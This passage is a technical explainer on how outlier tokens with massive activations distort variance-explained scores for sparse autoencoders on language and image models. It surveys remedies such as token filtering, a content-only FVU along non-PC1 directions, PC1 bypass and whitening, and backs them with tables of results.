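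It is less clear how much massive activations cause attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats sinks as a consequence of massive activations. Once the first token's activation has grown, it points in nearly the same direction for every input, so its key in later heads is nearly the same each time. Consistent with this, massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama (*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, 2026).

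However, attention sinks can persist when massive activations shrink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an added gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a similar result for a change that weakens the training signal along part of the attention layer. Other redesigns have less effect on massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they still form when the residual stream is split into an erasable part and a protected part.

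For someone scoring an SAE, the dispute matters less than how much outlier size varies between models. One has to look at the token norms to see how large the outliers are, because neither the presence of attention sinks nor the model family shows this.

### How 1% of tokens can set the score

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the tokens all lie at one point, at distance $D$ from the centre of the ordinary tokens, and the ordinary tokens have variance $V_o$ around that centre. The variance of all tokens together is

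$$V = (1-p)\,V_o + p(1-p)\,D^2$$

The second term comes entirely from the gap between the two groups. With $p = 1\%$, $D = 3{,}000$ and $V_o = 3{,}600$, round numbers of about the size found in GPT-2, the first term is 3,564 and the second is 89,100, so the gap accounts for 96% of the variance. The gap lies along a single direction, which is why PC1 dominates in models with massive activations.

The pooled FVE of an imaginary SAE on these tokens depends heavily on what it does with the outliers:

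| What the SAE does | Pooled FVE |
|---|---|
| Places each token at the centre of its group and captures nothing else | 96.2% |
| Reproduces the outliers exactly and leaves 30% of the ordinary variance unexplained | 98.8% |
| Reproduces the outliers exactly and leaves 10% of the ordinary variance unexplained | 99.6% |
| Reproduces every ordinary token exactly and places the outliers a third of the way short | 89.2% |

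An SAE that can only tell outliers from other tokens has higher variance explained than one that reconstructs 99% of tokens perfectly but fails on the outliers. Among SAEs that reconstruct the outliers well, a threefold difference in error on ordinary text changes variance explained by less than one percentage point.

Anyone who drops the outliers should also recompute the mean. In the example, the outliers pull the overall mean 30 units away from the centre of the ordinary tokens. Keeping the old mean raises the ordinary tokens' average squared distance from 3,600 to 4,500, so an SAE that leaves 30% of their variance unexplained appears to leave only 24%.

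### Dropping the first position

Leaving out the first token would solve the problem if massive activations occurred only there. Delisle and Tan tested this in a study of ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Qwen-2.5-7B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the output of a middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They treated each text entry as its own sequence and cut it off at 128 tokens.

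For the token test they took up to 128 held-out sequences, removed some of the tokens, and fitted PC1 again on the rest. First positions made up only about 1.3% of the tokens. The table gives PC1's share of the variance for the six models they tested:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
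| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position removes the dominant direction almost completely in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in the Pythia models or Qwen-2.5-7B, because other tokens in those models also have massive activations. In a larger sample, Delisle and Tan counted 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens as having large norms, compared with 1.9% for Qwen and 2.9% for Pythia-1.4B.

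Excluding the first position lowers PC1's share of the variance in Qwen only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but it removes more than half of the imbalance between PC1 and the other directions. PC1 has roughly 770 times as much variance as all other directions combined when all tokens are counted, and roughly 310 times as much without the first position. That is still enough for PC1 to determine the pooled score.

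Gemma-2-2B needs the special tokens removed as well, probably because of padding. Delisle and Tan dropped the first slot of each row in the token array. If the software pads short texts at the front, that slot contains padding and the real start-of-text token comes later. Their figures fit this explanation. With a limit of 512 tokens, which none of the texts reached, dropping the first slot left PC1's share unchanged at 70.8%, as expected if the slot held only padding. It is therefore safer to find the start token by its ID than by its position in the array.

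Another option is to run the model without a start token, but unlike leaving that token out of the score, this changes the activations. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share across all tokens fell to 9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose to 98%, and dropping the first position then lowered it only to 91%. Without a start token, Llama apparently also forms large activations at later tokens.

### Filtering by norm

A more general method is to drop every token whose activation vector is much longer than usual, wherever it occurs. The Qwen Team did this to stabilise training of the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which cover seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The outliers appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. The report does not give the cutoff.

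Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on six of the SAEs for Qwen3-8B. These are their results for the middle cutoff, where $k$ is the number of active latents:

| Layer | $k$ | Tokens removed | FVU, all tokens | FVU, remaining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 0.80% | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 100 | 0.80% | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.82% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
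| 18 | 100 | 0.82% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.82% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.82% | 0.06 | 0.24 |

At layer 7, the SAE with 50 active latents has an FVU above 1 on all tokens, so it scores worse than predicting the mean activation every time. Excluding 0.8% of the tokens lowers its FVU to 0.24. At layer 18, the same filter raises the FVU from 0.23 to 0.33.

Both results arise because PC1 accounts for more than 99% of the variance of all tokens at each layer, so the FVU on all tokens almost entirely measures the error on the outliers. At layer 7 the SAE fails to reconstruct the outliers, which is unsurprising if its training data left them out. At layer 18 it reconstructs them with a smaller relative error than ordinary tokens, so including them lowers the FVU. The FVU on all tokens therefore doesn't describe how well the SAE reconstructs the other 99% of the text at either layer.

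The choice of tokens can also reverse a comparison between SAEs. At layer 7, the SAE with 100 active latents has a higher FVU than the SAE with 50 when all tokens are counted, but a lower FVU on the remaining tokens. A researcher who chose between them by FVU on all tokens would pick the SAE that does worse on nearly all of them.

Norm filtering has its own weakness, because the results can depend on the cutoff. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs gave the same results, so there is a wide gap between ordinary and outlying norms. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed almost nothing, and the FVU with 50 active latents stayed at 0.07 instead of rising to 0.28. A histogram of each layer's norms is easy to make and would show whether a cutoff falls in a gap.

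### Context length

Evaluators usually cut text into pieces of a fixed length before running the model. One in every 128 tokens is a first token when the pieces are 128 tokens long, but only one in 2,049 when they are 2,049 tokens long. Counting every token therefore gives the outliers much more weight in some evaluations than in others.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect on a publicly released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, which has 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token. They scored about 100,000 tokens at each length:

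| Context length | Tokens counted | PC1's share of variance | Pooled FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| 128 | Without first position | 80.0% | 96.0% |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 93.7% |
| 512 | Without first position | 55.0% | 91.4% |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| 2,049 | Without end-of-text tokens | 31.6% | 87.8% |

For the same SAE, the unexplained fraction is five times as large at 2,049 tokens as at 128. Outside PC1, the SAE reconstructs the activation about equally well at both lengths, leaving between 18% and 19% unexplained. The overall fraction rises because the longer pieces contain fewer of the outliers that raise variance explained.

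Even without the first position, results at different lengths are not comparable, since the FVE still falls from 96.0% to 91.4% between 128 and 512 tokens. Pythia's other outliers may also become rarer in longer pieces. Sun and colleagues observed that in Mixtral, tokens with massive activations mostly come early in a long text.

Published evaluations use contexts of widely different lengths. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens in all their experiments, whereas Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, evaluated their SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens. First tokens are therefore sixteen times as common in the shorter contexts. Gao and colleagues believe that scaling activations to unit norm reduces the weight of first positions in their results, but this doesn't help anyone who keeps the original norms.

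### Whether the outliers should count

An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports both sides. They changed LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations at the layer where these first appear, then ran the rest of the model. When they set the four values to zero, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia text. Setting the values to their averages left perplexity at 5.47. Setting four ordinary values to zero did not change it either.

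The model therefore needs these values, but they contain almost no information about the particular text. An SAE that reproduces them has learned a constant, which is a good reason not to let them dominate a score that readers will take as evidence about the dictionary's many other directions. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, makes the related point about training that the start token should be easy to reconstruct because its activation is always the same, so an SAE that can vary the number of active latents could save some for harder tokens.

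The argument for counting outlier tokens is that even a small relative error in reconstructing them can do a lot of damage to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that activations at the first position in GPT-2 have norms more than ten times as large as those at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last one. These activations are extremely easy to reconstruct by normalized MSE (Gao and colleagues' name for the FVU). Yet at the layers with large norms, replacing the activations with their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions much more at the first position than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component is used mainly by attention at later tokens. If so, an evaluation that ignores first positions could miss a fault that affects the rest of the text.

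Leaving outliers out of the training data is riskier than leaving them out of the score. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations no longer than ten times the median, then tested them on all tokens and on the tokens below the cutoff. The table compares their FVU with that of SAEs trained on everything:

| Model | All tokens: trained on everything | All tokens: trained on filtered data | Below cutoff: trained on everything | Below cutoff: trained on filtered data |
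|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.004 | 3.53 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 6.44 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

Filtering the training data improved the fit to ordinary tokens by about 1% or less in three models and made it worse in Qwen. The filtered SAEs often did very badly on the tokens excluded from training. GPT-2's next-token loss was 5.32 with the filtered SAE's reconstructions in place of its activations, compared with 4.11 for the SAE trained on all tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the losses were 3.77 and 3.04.

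These losses come from using the SAE at every token, including those outside its training range. A user of a filtered SAE can keep the model's original activations at the excluded tokens and replace only the others. The resulting splice loss applies only to that procedure, and a paper should say so. Combining a variance score from filtered tokens with a splice loss from all tokens, or the reverse, would be misleading because the two numbers would measure performance on different tasks.

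### What released SAEs leave out

Most of the large public collections exclude some tokens, but their rules differ. Lieberum and colleagues give the fullest account. They trained Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, without start-of-text, end-of-text or padding tokens, and excluded the same tokens when computing the SAEs' scores. Delisle and Tan list the same exclusions for its successor, Gemma Scope 2, and for *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

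| Collection | Models | Tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Start, end and padding |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Start, end and padding |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Start, end and padding |
| Qwen Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Activations with extremely large norms; cutoff not published |

Excluding special tokens works well for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, whose outliers are mostly at the start token, but it would do little for other models. GPT-2's standard tokenizer doesn't add a start token, so the outlier at the first position is usually an ordinary word, which the rule would keep. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after excluding both the first position and the special tokens. A score that excludes special tokens may therefore still include massive activations.

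The rule also affects anyone who downloads one of these SAEs. Evaluation code that adds a start token and scores every position will test the SAE on activations it wasn't trained on, and one such token per sequence can determine the result. An FVU near or above 1 on a well-regarded SAE is a reason to check the token mask before concluding the SAE is bad.

No single choice of tokens suits every purpose, but it takes almost no extra compute to calculate the pooled FVE twice from the same activations, once on all tokens and once without those above a norm cutoff. If the two scores agree, the choice hardly matters for that model and layer. If they differ, the score without the outliers better reflects how well the SAE reconstructs ordinary text, and the paper should report with it the cutoff, the share of tokens removed, the context length and how the start token was treated.

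## Splitting the score by direction

One way to keep outlier tokens from determining the score is to leave them out. Another is to count every token but score PC1, the direction along which the outliers lie, separately from all other directions. The two parts add up exactly to the ordinary FVU, and the split needs no norm cutoff.

### Total error and content error

Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1. Each error vector has a component along $v_1$ and a remainder $e_{t,\perp}$ perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras

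$$\|e_t\|^2 = (v_1 \cdot e_t)^2 + \|e_{t,\perp}\|^2$$

An activation's squared distance from the mean splits in the same way. Let $V$ be the sum of these squared distances over all tokens, and $w_1$ the share of $V$ that lies along PC1. Each part of the error then has its own FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} = \frac{\sum_t (v_1 \cdot e_t)^2}{w_1 V}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{\sum_t \|e_{t,\perp}\|^2}{(1-w_1)\,V}$$

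The two numerators add up to the total squared error, which gives

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The term "content" for everything outside PC1 comes from Delisle and Tan. The equation holds for any fixed direction, as long as $w_1$ comes from the same tokens as the error.

If an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term is close to zero and

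$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan call $1/(1-w_1)$ the dominance factor. It is 10 when PC1 has 90% of the variance and 100 when PC1 has 99%. An exact version needs one more quantity, the share $s$ of the squared error that lies along PC1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} = \frac{1-s}{1-w_1}$$

Since $1-s$ can't exceed 1, the content FVU is at most the total FVU divided by $1-w_1$. Someone who has only a published score can calculate this limit by measuring $w_1$ on the same tokens.

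### An example with three directions

The same reasoning extends to all $d$ principal components. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$ and $\mathrm{FVU}_i$ the unexplained fraction along it, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{FVU}_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Suppose activations vary along only three directions, with variances of 96, 3 and 1. An SAE explains all of the variance along the first direction, half along the second and none along the third.

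| Direction | Variance | Unexplained fraction | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 96 | 0% | 0 |
| PC2 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| PC3 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 2.5% | 2.5 |

The FVE is 97.5%. Outside PC1, the SAE leaves 2.5 of 4 units unexplained, so the content FVU is 62.5%. The dominance factor gives the same answer, because 2.5% divided by 0.04 is 62.5%. Losing PC3 altogether lowers this SAE's FVE by one percentage point, about as much as a 1% error along PC1 would.

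Removing PC2 as well would raise the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance to 100%, so the result depends on how many components the evaluator removes. Real residual streams usually have a natural cutoff. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, for example, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 92.4% of the variance and PC2 for only 0.7%. Where the variance falls off more gradually, plotting the unexplained fraction against the number of components removed is better than choosing one cutoff.

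### When one direction dominates

A theorem by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, shows why one massive activation is enough to create a dominant direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every activation onto the first token's direction captures all of $M$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of $R$, which depends on how closely the other tokens align with the first. The best single direction must capture at least as much, so its share of the total squared length is at least

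$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

If the first token has 20 times the squared length of all the others combined, the share is at least 20/21, or 95%, even when $\alpha$ is zero. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, this lower limit was almost equal to the measured share. The theorem is about lengths measured from the origin, whereas PC1 is based on distances from the mean, but subtracting the mean changes little when outliers are rare and very far away.

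Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found the same concentration while studying how models encode words. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two principal components were enough to explain between 50% and 90% of the variance, compared with hundreds in Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 alone explained 97% in Llama-3.1-8B, but they used different tokens. Li and Subramani collected activations only at nouns, verbs and adjectives, which excludes the start token, where Llama's outliers mostly occur. In GPT-2, however, a noun at the beginning of a sentence can be an outlier.

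The concentration also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share as 10% after the first layer, 59% after the third, 91–93% from the fourth to the eighth, and 45% after the eleventh. It stayed at about 4–5% throughout untrained copies of the model, so training produces the dominance. The dominance factor in this model ranges from about 1.1 to 15, so total FVU could differ severalfold between two layers with the same content error.

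### Results for nine language models

Delisle and Tan scored their TopK SAEs, each with 64 active latents, on 200,000 tokens of held-out Wikipedia text.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
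| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, and the dominance factor predicted the ratio to within 0.2% in every model. Qwen's SAEs have the lowest total FVU and the highest content FVU. Gemma-2-9B's total FVU is 180 times Qwen's, although its SAEs reconstruct content better.

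A baseline reconstruction that uses only the mean and the exact PC1 component, which takes one number per token, has an FVE equal to $w_1$, or 99.89% for Qwen. The SAE's 99.96% is only 0.07 percentage points higher, but that improvement is 67% of the variance the baseline leaves unexplained.

Delisle and Tan also compared the SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses perpendicular directions in place of a learned dictionary. A fixed version kept the next 64 components after PC1 for every token. An adaptive version kept the 64 components outside PC1 with the largest coefficients for each token, which is closer to how a TopK SAE works. The fixed version left 34–74% of the content variance unexplained, the adaptive version 21–64%, and the SAEs 12–32%. In GPT-2, the three figures were 54%, 36% and 14%, respectively. Qwen's SAE had the smallest advantage, leaving 32% unexplained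 compared with 47% for adaptive PCA.

The SAEs therefore capture much more of the content than PCA does with the same number of coefficients. The comparison slightly favours PCA because it didn't need any of its 64 coefficients for PC1, and slightly favours the SAEs because they choose from four times as many directions. A content FVU of 14% or 33% is a substantial error, but it doesn't mean the dictionary has failed.

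### Released dictionaries

Most people use SAEs that someone else trained, often with preprocessing that reduces PC1's dominance. Delisle and Tan tested 44 such SAEs from four collections on 128-token contexts, then six from Qwen Scope and one for Pythia-160M.

| Collection | Median ratio of content to total FVU | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.03 | 1.03 |
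| Gemma Scope | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen Scope, without extreme norms | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

The split matters at one Gemma Scope layer, although the median does not show it. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, an SAE with 35 active latents had a total FVU of 25% and a content FVU of 39%. All four SAEs tested at that layer had the same ratio of content FVU to total FVU, 1.56, despite different widths and sparsity levels. The dominance factor predicts this because $w_1$ depends on the activations and not on the dictionary.

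For the Pythia SAE, the ratio was 8.1 with contexts of 128 tokens and 1.5 with contexts of 2,049. OpenAI's ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on activations centred and scaled token by token using Gao and colleagues' method.

An SAE can have a low ratio and still have a high error. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller Llama Scope SAE has a total FVU of 37%, while Delisle and Tan's SAE for the same layer has 0.83%. The Llama Scope SAE is 45 times worse by total FVU, but the content FVUs are much closer, at 38% and 26%. Some of that gap is expected because the Llama Scope SAE uses 32 active latents per token instead of 64.

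Outlier tokens can also inflate content FVU, as they do in Qwen Scope. The layer-7 SAE with 50 active latents had a total FVU just above 1 on all tokens, but its content FVU is 178. This means its squared error outside PC1 is 178 times the variance there. The SAE produces large errors in many directions on the extreme activations that its training data lacked, and only about half of its squared error lies along PC1. Without those tokens, its content FVU falls to 0.25.

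Removing PC1 from the score does not remove the outlier tokens' errors in other directions, so it can be worth excluding those tokens too. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, the 1.9% of tokens with large norms contribute about a quarter of the content error. Filtering by norm alone isn't enough for that model either, because on the tokens below ten times the median norm, the total FVU is 1.4% and the content FVU is 28%.

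### Image models with and without registers

Meta's image model DINOv2 gives a cleaner test because it has versions with and without outliers. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. Vision transformers of this kind reuse some background patches for internal computation, and the activations of those patches have very large norms. The version without these outliers has registers, which are extra tokens used for this computation instead.

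Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on layer 8 patch activations from four versions of the model. One version had no registers, and Meta had trained another with four. In the other two, Delisle and Tan redirected the output of a few neurons to a register without retraining the model.

| Version of DINOv2 | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
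| No registers | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Added register, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.9% |
| Added register, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% |

The SAE for the version trained with registers looks far worse by variance explained, at 57% against 99%. Most of this difference arises because one direction that was easy to reconstruct disappears. Redirecting two neurons multiplied the total FVU by more than six but barely changed the content FVU. The content FVU rises by about ten percentage points in the two versions with almost no outliers, so registers may also make the remaining activations harder to reconstruct. The experiment used only 512 training images and 128 test images.

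### Routing PC1 around the SAE

Measuring content FVU corrects the score of an existing SAE. Delisle and Tan also propose a change to training, which they call PC1 bypass. They compute the mean and PC1 from the training activations, subtract both from each activation, and train the SAE on what is left. When they put the reconstruction into the language model, they add the exact PC1 component back:

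$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z + \big(v_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)\,v_1$$

The language model still receives its PC1 signal, and the SAE doesn't have to represent it. This requires one additional, non-sparse coefficient per token.

| Model | Relative fall in content FVU | Splice cost, standard SAE | Splice cost, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
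| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.4% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.2% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The improvement is large in Qwen and small elsewhere. On a massive-activation token, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1, and bypass frees those latents to represent content. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, this affects few tokens, because ordinary tokens use only one to three such latents. In Qwen, ordinary tokens use 27, so PC1 takes up over 40% of the SAE's active latents even on ordinary text.

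Bypass has 65 coefficients per token where the standard SAE has 64, so some of the gain could come from the extra coefficient. Delisle and Tan checked by retraining with 63 latents plus the PC1 coefficient. Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in content FVU, and the other three models tested kept 68–80%. In DINOv2, routing a random direction around the SAE did not improve content FVU. Reserving a latent for PC1 inside an ordinary SAE didn't work either. When they started training in GPT-2 with one latent pointing along PC1, the median content FVU rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

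The splice costs in the table come from one training run per model. In a separate comparison with three runs but fewer test sequences, GPT-2's loss was 4.114 with either the standard SAE or bypass, and 4.116 with bypass at the matched budget, so its 8% reduction in splice cost may not be real. Qwen's improvement appeared in both comparisons.

Content FVU is a better measure than total FVU for comparing a bypass SAE with a standard one. The exact PC1 component alone guarantees a high variance explained, and in GPT-2 the total FVU changes only from 0.443% to 0.433%.

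### Whitening

Content FVU removes one direction and still weights the others by their variance. Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same weight. It rotates the centred activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{u_i \cdot (x - \bar{x})}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the unit vector along component $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, every component of $y$ has variance 1, and the FVU of a reconstruction in these coordinates is the plain average of the unexplained fractions:

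$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{white}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{FVU}_i$$

In the three-direction example this is 50%. The formula resembles the per-dimension score but uses the data's own directions instead of the coordinate axes, so rotating the activations doesn't change the result.

Researchers have mostly used whitening to train SAEs, not to score them. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied dead latents, which never activate. Subtracting the mean activation revived most of them. Whitening solved the problem in the few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, that still had many dead latents. Those latents were dead because the variance lay in a small number of directions, and most latents could never rank among the $k$ largest.

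*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) used SAEBench to compare ReLU and TopK SAEs trained with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. With whitening, explained variance fell by about 5%, from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK. The sparse probing score, which measures how accurately a single latent can classify text in 35 yes-or-no tasks, rose by about 7%, from roughly 0.76 to 0.81 for both SAE types. The ReLU SAEs also improved on tests of isolating individual concepts, while the TopK SAEs showed no significant change.

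In these experiments, SAEs with lower variance explained had latents that were more useful for classification. The reason is less certain. Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the lower score to weighting all directions equally. But they say they undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, so the loss still gave high-variance directions more weight. The whitening could have affected the score only through the encoder's inputs, the sparsity penalty and the course of training.

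Delisle and Tan tested whitening on four models, with these results:

| Model | Total FVU: standard | Total FVU: whitened | Content FVU: standard | Content FVU: whitened | Loss with SAE: standard | Loss with SAE: whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.040% | 0.096% | 32.3% | 19.6% | 2.505 | 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | 0.43% | 0.49% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 4.114 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% | 0.95% | 22.1% | 21.8% | 3.196 | 3.202 |
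| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 4.9% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 3.042 | 3.041 |

In Qwen, the whitened SAE had 2.4 times the total error of the standard SAE but 39% less content error, and the language model's predictions improved. Someone choosing by variance explained would have kept the standard SAE. About three quarters of the whitened SAE's error lay along PC1, but that error was less than 0.1% of the variance along PC1. Bypass at the matched budget had a quarter of the whitened SAE's total error and the same loss, 2.465.

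The Qwen result is weaker evidence about equal weights than it appears to be. Delisle and Tan set $\varepsilon$ to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, the variances of the other 3,583 directions add up to only about 11 times $\varepsilon$, so no more than 11 of them can exceed it. For nearly all the rest, $\varepsilon$ makes up most of the divisor, so they keep roughly their original relative weights. Whitening Qwen's activations therefore mainly shrinks PC1, which would explain why the content FVU was so close to that of bypass (20.2% at the matched budget). In Gemma-2-2B, where the average direction outside PC1 has slightly more variance than $\varepsilon$, whitening changes the relative weights much more, and content FVU did not improve.

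### Equal weights and noise

Some directions with little variance may contain only noise, and with equal weights, an SAE scores better for reproducing that noise. Suppose a second SAE for the three-direction example reproduces PC1 and PC3 perfectly and loses PC2. Its total FVU is 3% and its content FVU is 75%, both worse than the first SAE's 2.5% and 62.5%. With equal weights, its FVU is 33%, better than the first SAE's 50%. This ranking is wrong if PC3 is noise, but it may be right if the model uses PC3 to distinguish a statement from its negation.

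Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge this problem: their SAEs may use some of their limited capacity on noisy directions. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces the risk by giving very small directions less weight, but the evaluator has to choose its value. Content FVU is a more cautious correction because it changes the treatment of just one direction, whose dominance has a known cause. Neither method can determine which directions a model uses, because variance doesn't contain that information.

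### What PC1 does

The model depends heavily on PC1, even though calling everything else "content" may suggest that PC1 is a nuisance that a good evaluation should discard. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with its average over all tokens and measured the next-token loss. They then repeated the test with the average for the token's position in the text, and with a random direction in place of PC1.

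| Model | Original loss | PC1 set to overall average | PC1 set to average for position | Random direction set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 3.005 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 3.162 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |

Removing the variation along PC1 damages every model, and damages Qwen severely. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, however, the average for each position works almost as well as the real value. PC1 must be large at the first token in these models, but a constant value is enough, as it was for LLaMA2-7B's massive activations. Qwen and Pythia also have outliers at later tokens, which a fixed value for each position cannot reproduce.

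Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link the dominant direction to attention sinks. In Llama-3-8B, they removed the feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token at the layer where the massive activation arises. The first token's norm then stayed close to that of other tokens, the dominant direction did not form, and the share of attention heads concentrating on the first token dropped from at least 85% to zero.

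Evidence also suggests that SAE latents for such directions reflect the model rather than accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens, some of which reconstruct PC1 in Gemma-2-2B. When they deleted these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no latents that activated this often. Deleting the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect. They argue that frequent latents have real functions, and they show functions for several kinds, such as tracking position or regulating how confident the model's predictions are. The retraining experiment shows that the signal was in the activations, but it does not show what the model uses PC1 for.

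Classifiers hardly need PC1 either. Delisle and Tan trained them on four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Average accuracy was 86.2% with Qwen's full activations, 86.3% without PC1, and 38.7% with PC1 alone.

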